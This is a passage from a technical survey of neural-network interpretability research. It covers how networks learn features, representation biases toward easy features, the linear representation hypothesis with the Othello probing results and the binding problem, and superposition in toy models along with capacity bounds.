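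*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that predicts when each drop in error occurs and how large it is. All neurons begin dormant, with tiny weights. Each grows slowly while turning towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error. The first to reach a certain size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the error stops falling, and the process repeats with the error that remains. Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient descent for one kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero. For other networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulations.

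They also applied the procedure to a network that squares its weighted sums and adds numbers modulo 20. The code for each number was a shifted copy of the same list of 20 values, built from three cosine waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. The estimated time to learn a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong takes eight times as long from the same starting point. However, if each number has its own input unit, as in most earlier experiments, all frequencies are equally strong, so this result can't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned its particular five frequencies.

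### More data, different features

The features a network learns also depend on how many examples it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimize the combined length of a rule and the corrections needed to recover the labels from it. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of correction per label, while a complex feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 2,475 examples, after which the complex feature does. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks given more data moved from simple to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor.

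In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) asked how many examples a network needs to learn features made of other features. They generated artificial data with nested substitution rules, which they call the Random Hierarchy Model. For example, class A might become PQ or RS, and P might then become ab or cd. Here ab and cd are synonyms, since replacing one with the other never changes the class. No pair can stand for two different features, so a network can in principle recover the class by reversing the substitutions from the lowest level up.

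One version had 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 rules for each symbol and 3 levels of rules. Each input is then 8 symbols long, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

n·mᴸ

examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms for each feature and L the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or 0.02% of the possible inputs. Networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs in a two-level version, which at three levels would probably mean millions. Depth wasn't enough by itself, because deep networks in the lazy regime also needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the length of the input.

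Deep networks can succeed with so few examples because synonyms are as common as one another within any class. There are 64 possible pairs of symbols and 8 classes, so among 4,096 examples, each pair appears in a given position with a given class about 4,096/(64 × 8) = 8 times. Chance makes a count of 8 vary by about √8, or 35%. The random choice of rules also makes some groups of synonyms more common in a class than others, again by about 35%. With fewer examples, the chance variation is larger than these differences and obscures them.

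Gradient descent can group synonyms without explicitly counting pairs. In a simplified two-layer network, Cagnetta and colleagues show that its first step changes a neuron's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs with each class. With enough data, the neuron therefore responds the same way to all synonyms. A higher-level feature in these networks is what a group of such interchangeable pairs has in common. To test this in full networks, they swapped synonyms in the input and measured how far the activation vector moved, relative to the distance between the vectors for two random inputs. Given enough examples, swapping the lowest-level synonyms hardly affected the second layer or any later one, and swapping synonyms one level up hardly affected the third.

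All the levels became learnable at about the same number of examples. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that no pair was more common in one class than another, even deep networks did little better than guessing after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. The parity problem is the smallest case of a task with these changed rules. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that a network needs between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the range depends on guesses about how many levels and synonyms photographs have.

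### An easy feature and a hard one

In the linear network, the pattern of strength 3 ends up with three times as much variance in the hidden layer as the pattern of strength 1. It also contributes nine times as much variance to the output, so its prominence reflects its importance. Lampinen and colleagues separated prominence from importance by training networks to compute an easy and a hard feature of the same list of bits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, which the main experiments repeated in four places. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1 (their parity). The remaining bits were noise. Both outputs were weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles from that layer on.

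The measure was the share of the layer's variance that a feature explains:

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − h‖² / E‖h‖²

Here h is the activation vector and f is the feature's value, both with their averages subtracted, and W holds the weights that best predict h from f. Suppose the easy feature moves the vector by ±3.16 along one direction, the hard feature moves it by ±1 along a perpendicular direction, and everything else adds a variance of 9. The total variance is then 10 + 1 + 9 = 20, so the easy feature explains 50% and the hard one 5%.

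The trained networks in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) were close to this example. Their outputs were perfectly accurate for both features on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Accuracy doesn't reveal the gap because the output layer can make up for a weak feature with larger weights. To check that the network used both directions, Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the difference between the average vectors for inputs with and without each feature. This could flip every answer for one feature without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change.

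The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning parity. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on parity first to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap in variance between the two features, but the easy feature still had more.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the many ways to compute a parity. Different methods produce different intermediate features, as with the counting and difference networks for XOR, and the variance of those features doesn't count towards the parity. To include it, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four bits explained together. The gap disappeared for networks that had learned parity first, and in some cases the hard feature's bits explained slightly more. The gap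 remained large for networks that had learned both features together, so the order of learning also contributes.

Features present in 10% of inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no property has a variance of 0.09 when present in 10% of inputs and 0.25 when present in 50%. The rarer feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if both had directions of the same length.

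The bias towards easy features was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller starting weights. But with moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, Adam and several other training algorithms eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

### Transformers and image networks

Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers in which an encoder reads 40 letters and a decoder reports eight properties of them in sequence. Simpler properties and those reported earlier explained more of the variance in the decoder's representations just before each answer. No property explained much of the variance in the encoder, but those that involved more letters tended to explain more.

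On strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated the decoder, as its simplicity would suggest, but the maximum nesting depth dominated the encoder. On English sentences, a noun's identity explained more of the decoder's variance than whether it was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible answers matters because each answer has its own output.

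Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to identify the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn, and it dominated in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, shape dominated, though the networks had learned colour first. When the picture contained other objects, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly. Whether two objects match in some property is harder to compute than the property itself, and it explained less variance in both kinds of network. The researchers used small models and artificial data, but they cite broadly compatible results from ResNets trained on ImageNet.

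### What the largest components miss

How strongly a representation encodes a feature depends on how hard the feature was to compute, when the network learned it, how common it was and how much it matters to the output. Many analysis methods nevertheless start with whatever varies most. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions along which activation vectors vary most and usually discards the rest. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest components, a network still output the easy bit perfectly but did no better than chance on the parity. It needed at least four components to beat chance. In a network trained to output four easy bits and a parity, the parity first appeared in the sixth component.

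Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. Representational similarity analysis, a common method in neuroscience, compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in each. By this measure, two networks that both computed parities were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only single bits. The bias can also affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the new label reliably and equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

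Sparse autoencoders may have this problem too, because their training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction. In the example with total variance 20, a dictionary without the hard feature could still explain 95% of the variance, but the network would then do no better than chance on the parity. Lampinen and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. Interventions can reveal whether a weak feature matters, but researchers often test only the strongest signals. Lampinen and colleagues could account for most of the gap in their small networks only because they had chosen the features themselves.

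## Features as directions that add up

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

a(x) = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for input x, and dᵢ is its direction, which is the same for every input. The lemon's vector in the imaginary fruit network, 2(0.6, 0.8) + 1(0.8, −0.6), has this form. The name became common after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues found only five papers that used the phrase by the end of that year, a few of them from psychology, and 612 by December 2025.

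"Linear" describes only the step from the features' values to the activations. The features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues stress. For example, no weighted sum of four bits approximates their parity. Yet in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, adding or subtracting a single vector flipped the parity answer. A network may need several layers to compute a feature and still store the result along a direction.

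One reason to expect networks to store features along directions is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can read such a feature in one step. These sums make up most of a network's arithmetic. Networks can store information in other ways, but later layers then need extra steps to recover it, which Elhage and colleagues think is generally inefficient. This argument better supports the claim that many features are linear than the claim that all of them are, since a network with dozens of layers has room for some extra steps.

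### Different claims with the same name

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic separated two claims that the formula combines. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, so its value is a single number, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. A day-of-the-week feature whose values lie on a circle isn't one-dimensional, but it could still add to other features and scale. Olah considers addition and scaling much more important, because without them researchers would have to rethink how to interpret weights. If features add, a given amount of yellowness always contributes the same amount to a neuron's weighted sum, whereas otherwise its contribution could depend on roundness and everything else in the picture.

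Scaling a vector doesn't always change a feature's intensity, either. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time, and Lee and colleagues cite some that distinguish a token's position by the length of a vector. Doubling such a vector would change the position it stands for.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes writing features into a vector from reading them out. Suppose one neuron stores two digits x and y as 10x + y, so that 4 and 7 give 47. Each digit contributes an amount proportional to its value, and the two amounts add. But if the digits are random and independent, the best linear probe explains 99% of the variance in x and only 1% of the variance in y. A nonlinear probe could recover both exactly.

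Even when a linear probe works, the vector used to read a feature may differ from the vector used to write it. Suppose one feature is written along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If their values are 2 and 1, the activation vector is (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 2.6, which is too high because the second feature contributes 0.6. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the first feature's value.

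In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to connect three versions of the hypothesis. In the subspace version, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all point in the same direction. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept, for example whether the next word will be feminine. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector changes the concept, so a model that was about to write "king" writes "queen" instead.

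The connection comes from a language model's last step. The model gives each possible next word y a score h·u_y, where h is the final activation vector and u_y is a vector of output weights for that word. It then converts the scores to probabilities in such a way that

log(P(queen)/P(king)) = h·(u_queen − u_king)

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a probe for the choice between the two words. If the differences for other pairs of masculine and feminine words are parallel to this one, a single direction measures gender for all of them.

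To get from this reading vector to a vector that researchers can add, Park and colleagues change how they measure angles. They choose an inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. In the example with two features, the matrix

M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

does this. The ordinary dot product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6, but with M in between it is zero. Multiplying the writing vector (1, 0) by M gives (1, −0.75), which is the reading vector.

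According to Lee and colleagues, experiments on the last layer of LLaMA 2 supported this account for concepts such as gender, plurals and translation, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. They add that the evidence about angles is weaker than it looked, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The derivation applies only to the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the derivation covers only concepts with two opposite values that single tokens can express, and that one pair of tokens may differ in several concepts. "King" and "queen", for instance, differ in gender but are also different playing cards. *The Geometry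 of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to features with no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal, but the extended theory still applies only to the last layer.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. For example, stretching a layer along one axis changes the angles between directions, but a linear probe can still extract the same information by using different weights. The stretched layer is therefore equivalent to the original under the measurement version of the hypothesis, but not under a version that makes claims about angles.

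Researchers distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. Most of the evidence concerns particular features in particular networks, so it bears mainly on the weak version.

### Word analogies

The oldest well-known evidence that features add comes from word embeddings. If gender and royalty are features that add, then "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be close to "queen". Researchers test many such analogies by computing the predicted vector and checking whether the embedding closest to it in direction belongs to the correct word.

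GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test. It scored below 30% on a larger test in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016). Lee and colleagues use this gap to argue that results about linearity depend on the test data and the relations tested, as well as the embeddings.

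The low score undermines any general claim that relations between words are fixed directions, but it doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information. The test requires the same difference to work for every pair in a relation, and the result to be closer to the right word than to any other in the vocabulary. A relation could be present in a more complicated form and still fail.

### Black and white, mine and yours

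The Othello network, in which linear probes failed with one set of labels and succeeded with another, is a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what there is to represent. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The network is a small transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers in its running vector. It learned to predict which moves were legal next from lists of moves such as A4, without any description of the board.

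*Emergent World Representations* (2022) labelled each square black, white or empty, and found that nonlinear probes recovered the board much better than linear ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. The table gives the accuracy at three of the eight depths they probed.

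| Probe | First depth | Fourth depth | Seventh depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%.

The pattern makes sense if the network stores "mine or yours" for each square along one direction and whose turn it is along another. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move; otherwise it is white. Colour is therefore an XOR of the two stored features. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this, but no weighted sum can. The score of 75% also fits. Slightly more than half the squares are full in an average position, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would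 score about 73%.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. If every disc changed colour and the other player were to move, the same moves would be legal.

To test whether the network used these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed one square at a time by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the running vector at each layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, because they still matched the old board. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated editing method from the original study (0.12), and erasing a disc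 left 0.02.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, although changing the directions that represent the board still changed its moves at that stage. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on the game. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

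The effect of the labels supports a remark by Elhage and colleagues that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. Researchers could therefore defend the hypothesis by inventing new features whenever the old ones fail. The Othello result avoids this problem because the new labels follow from the rules of the game and the interventions gave the predicted results.

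### Frequent and rare relations

Language models also store facts that relate one thing to another, such as a country and its capital. Researchers can test whether a relation is linear by looking for a matrix W and a vector b such that

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is an activation vector for the subject ("France") in a middle layer and o is the final activation vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The same W and b have to work for every pair in the relation. Word analogies are the special case where W leaves s unchanged, so this test is more lenient. Even so, earlier work found that the approximation held for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations.

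Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, suspected that the difference came from how often the facts appeared in the model's training data. They studied 25 relations in three models and counted how often each subject and object appeared together there. For each relation, they estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the formula to edit the representations of subjects, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They measured linearity by how often such edits worked.

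This measure correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that subject and object appeared together, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). In the two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, relations became almost perfectly linear once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000. It didn't matter how early in training a relation passed the threshold. The link was strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use a formula fitted to one model to estimate roughly how often a term had appeared in another model's training data.

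This is a correlation, and some less frequent relations were linear too. Merullo and colleagues also suggest that rare features may be linear but harder to find with current methods. Lee and colleagues note that models had learned both countries' capitals and companies' chief executives well, but only the first relation was clearly linear, so failure to learn the rarer facts doesn't fully explain the pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, studies of common concepts will make networks look more linear than they are.

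### A red egg and a blue cube

The relations in that test are facts the model learned in training. A sum has more trouble with relations that hold only in the current input. Suppose one picture shows a red egg and a blue cube, and another shows a blue egg and a red cube. If a layer adds a direction for every attribute present, both pictures give

red + egg + blue + cube

and no later layer can tell them apart. The layer from the earlier example, with one number for colour and one for shape, does no better. A red egg is (1, −1) and a blue cube is (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 0), and so do a blue egg, (−1, −1), and a red cube, (1, 1).

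Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It also affects language, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) traces the argument that neural networks can't properly represent such relations back to 1988 and surveys the many replies to it.

One remedy is to use a separate feature for each pair, such as "red egg". This distinguishes the two pictures, but 100 colours and 1,000 shapes would need 100,000 directions instead of 1,100. The network would also have to learn about red eggs and red cubes separately. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think language models are unlikely to have an independent feature for every word in every grammatical position.

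Another is to give each object a slot. With four numbers, the first object could fill the first two and the second object the last two. The red egg and blue cube become (1, −1, −1, 1), and the blue egg and red cube become (−1, −1, 1, 1). In general, the vector for objects x and y is

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. The slots don't need separate coordinates. If A and B are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, the two copies of each feature will be nearly perpendicular, and later layers can read either slot with a little interference. However, slots need an order. A sentence supplies one through its subject and object, but in a picture nothing determines which object comes first.

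The tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed for this purpose in 1990, binds two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), egg (1, 0) and cube (0, 1). The product of a colour and a shape is a table with a row for each entry of the colour and a column for each entry of the shape. The pictures then become

red egg + blue cube = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
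blue egg + red cube = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

To find the colour of the egg, a later layer multiplies the table by the egg vector. This gives (1, 0), or red, for the first picture and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. With such simple vectors, the table has one entry for each pair. But if orange has a vector similar to red's, an orange egg automatically gets a table similar to a red egg's, which wouldn't happen if each pair had its own independent feature. The drawback is that two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a million products, which a network would have to compress into a shorter vector, with some error.

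McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks do something like this. They assigned each word or symbol a role, such as the subject of the sentence, and fitted a compressed sum of tensor products to the network's activation vectors. They then replaced the original vectors with the fitted ones and ran the network from there. The behaviour hardly changed, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They could also edit a vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

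The fitted formula also worked for words in new roles. For example, it correctly predicted vectors for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, although "scientist" was never the subject in the sentences used for fitting. If "scientist as subject" were an independent feature, the fitting sentences would not have revealed its direction. The experiment can't distinguish tensor products from slots, though. For a fixed role, compressing the product of a word and the role is the same as multiplying the word's vector by some matrix, which is how a slot works.

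Pairs, slots and compressed tensor products all give a sum of directions, so the linear representation hypothesis survives the binding problem, even though a sum of separate attributes does not. But the directions are no longer independent, and a method that treats them as a plain list will miss how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sparse autoencoder applied to vectors of the form x + Ay would find each feature twice, once for each slot, and they call these copies echo features. Someone trying to stop a model from writing toxic text might remove the copy that describes the previous word and leave the one that describes the current word. With tensor products, m features could turn into m² directions, many of them too rare to find. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in one language model's dictionary, which had no general feature for prepositions but had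 one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

Transformers have another option because they keep a separate vector for each token. Two tokens can carry matching tags in some part of their vectors, much as records in two database tables can share an ID number, and later layers can treat tokens with similar tags as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence for such tags in language models. The tags may be arbitrary and differ from text to text, in which case a probe for a particular meaning would not find them. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found linear structure in how models bind a person to an attribute, and proposes a different scheme for relations across a whole passage.

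### What could prove the hypothesis wrong

The weak version of the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute. When a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the features the hypothesis meant. Showing that one feature is linear is also little evidence that another is. Lee and colleagues give the example of two studies of "gender", where one turned "king" into "queen" and the other looked at biased sentences about nurses. A result for one model also need not hold for another, and new models appear constantly.

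Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about linearity is testable only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They call a feature f linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

E[loss(Wa(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

where the average is over the chosen data, the loss measures the probe's error, and ε is a tolerance set in advance. With a tolerance of 2% errors, "mine or yours" passes at the fourth depth of the Othello network and "black or white" fails. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention. Even a successful intervention may not tell the whole story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a direction that makes a model refuse requests needn't be the only way the model represents refusal.

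These requirements would prevent the common mistake of justifying a linear method for one layer with results about different features in another. But the definition covers only whether features can be read from activations. In the neuron that stores 10x + y, the second digit, y, fails the test even though both digits add and scale perfectly. A thousand successful probes also wouldn't show that an activation vector is the sum of those thousand features, because the rest of the vector could have any form.

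In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every vector is a sum of a few directions from one long, fixed list. They predict that sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries should keep the common features that smaller ones find, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur in both. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%.

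The predictions could have failed, so the general hypothesis is more testable than Lee and colleagues suggest. But common topics might reappear in every dictionary even if the sum were only a rough approximation. The results also don't show whether rarer features have the same form.

The strong version is easier to refute, and the counterexamples in recurrent networks probably refute it if taken literally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. It also mentions a deeper objection, that some of what researchers call features may not exist as separate objects in the activations and may result from how a circuit works. For example, a network that begins by adding the embeddings of two numbers will give the same answer for 3 + 9 and 9 + 3. The weights make the order irrelevant, so no activation vector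 has to represent that fact.

A defender could fairly answer that the hypothesis is only about properties of the input, and this is a property of the network. But that limits what the strong version could offer even if it were true. A developer might not be able to learn from a complete list of directions whether a model will mislead users, because that is also a property of the network.

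## Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model probably needs many more features than that. For example, models store information about people who are rarely mentioned. Elhage and colleagues say this is true of some of them, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens of text. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. Because of this overlap, an active feature produces a false signal along the directions of other features, which is called interference.

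Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, so finding polysemantic neurons in a layer doesn't prove that it stores more features than it has neurons.

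### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training produces superposition. Its input x is a list of m numbers, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network reads the feature by taking the dot product of h with the same direction. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that this would recover every feature exactly if the directions were perpendicular and had length 1. The bias b lets the network output an average value for features it doesn't store, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. Training minimises the average of

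Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the smallest case, two equally important features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. If W = (1, −1) and b = 0, then

h = x₁ − x₂
x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is inactive, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average. There are two of these errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

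The network could instead store one feature and always guess the mean of the other. Its loss would then be the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better if

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which means p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing costs 0.003 and storing one feature costs 0.031.

The ReLU makes this possible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows for a similar example that the best linear estimate of either feature from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. With a linear estimate, sharing therefore has the same total loss as storing one feature perfectly. At p = 0.1, the ReLU raises the explained variance to 95%.

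If the second feature has importance r < 1, the same comparison gives a threshold of 2r/(1 + 2.5r), so a feature a tenth as important as the first is worth keeping only if p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and found sharp boundaries between settings where the network dropped the second feature, stored both features in the one dimension, or stored only the second.

These thresholds compare only a few possible solutions. In a comment on the work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for all weights in a network without a bias, and found another solution when both features are common and important. In that solution, both weights are about 0.71, so the network stores the sum of the features and can't separate them. At exactly 1/√2, the loss is also p/3 − p²/4, so this solution doesn't beat sharing when p is below 4/7.

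### Triangles, pentagons and sudden jumps

In larger toy models, the overlapping directions form regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature that shares its dimension with no other feature scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

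With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few values, including 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 (features arranged as a tetrahedron) and 2/5 (a pentagon). The features had formed small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the others in its group.

The triangle works when only one of its three features is active. If that feature has value t, the other two receive −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. But if all three are active with the same value, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading h could distinguish these two cases.

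The arrangement of features can switch abruptly from one shape to another. Five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. As Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the others first moved towards it. At a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the fifth feature. Features also jumped from one value of D to another during training, and the loss fell when they did.

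Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that these shapes are at least partly specific to their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a quadratic version and found broadly the same conditions for dropping or sharing features, but Shi and colleagues report that this version favours one large group over many small ones. In the quadratic version, sharing helps only if the ratio of a feature's average fourth power to the square of its average square is above 3. This ratio is 1/p for a feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability p and otherwise 0, so such a feature meets the condition if p is below 1/3.

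Both models assume that features are independent. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), interference can help when features tend to occur together, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other.

### Room in high dimensions

Five directions in a plane overlap heavily, but in thousands of dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose each vector has d independent entries, each equally likely to be 1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1. The dot product of two vectors is an average of d random signs, so its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

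Large overlaps are extremely rare. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses the fact that the chance of a dot product larger than μ, in either direction, is at most

2e^(−dμ²/2)

For μ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, this is about 4 × 10⁻²². Ten billion random vectors form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is below 2%. Doubling the number of dimensions would roughly square the number of vectors that fit.

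Small overlaps can still add up. If k features are active with values of at most 1, and no two features overlap by more than μ, the interference on another feature could reach kμ. With ten active features and overlaps of 0.1, an inactive feature could look fully active in the worst case. Keeping all overlaps below ε/k is enough to keep every error below ε. For random vectors, the number of dimensions needed grows as 1/μ², so for a fixed ε it grows as k².

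*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no arrangement read by linear probes can do much better. The table gives the number of dimensions for m features with at most k active at once, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on ε.

| How features are read | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed linear probe for each feature | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
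| A nonlinear search for each input | k log(m/k) | not part of the new result |

With a billion features and 100 active at once, the formulas give at least 35,000 dimensions for linear probes and about 1,600 for the nonlinear search. The second result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, the search picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovers the features exactly, but a layer of neurons can't carry out such a search in one step.

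The linear results assume that the activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions and that every feature value is between −1 and 1. The probes must be accurate for every combination of up to k active features, but the directions and probes can be chosen optimally. The lower bound also requires that ε isn't too small for the given k and m. These results don't guarantee that training would find such an arrangement. Interference is also much larger in the worst case than on average. For random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference from ten active features is about 0.03, because most of it cancels.

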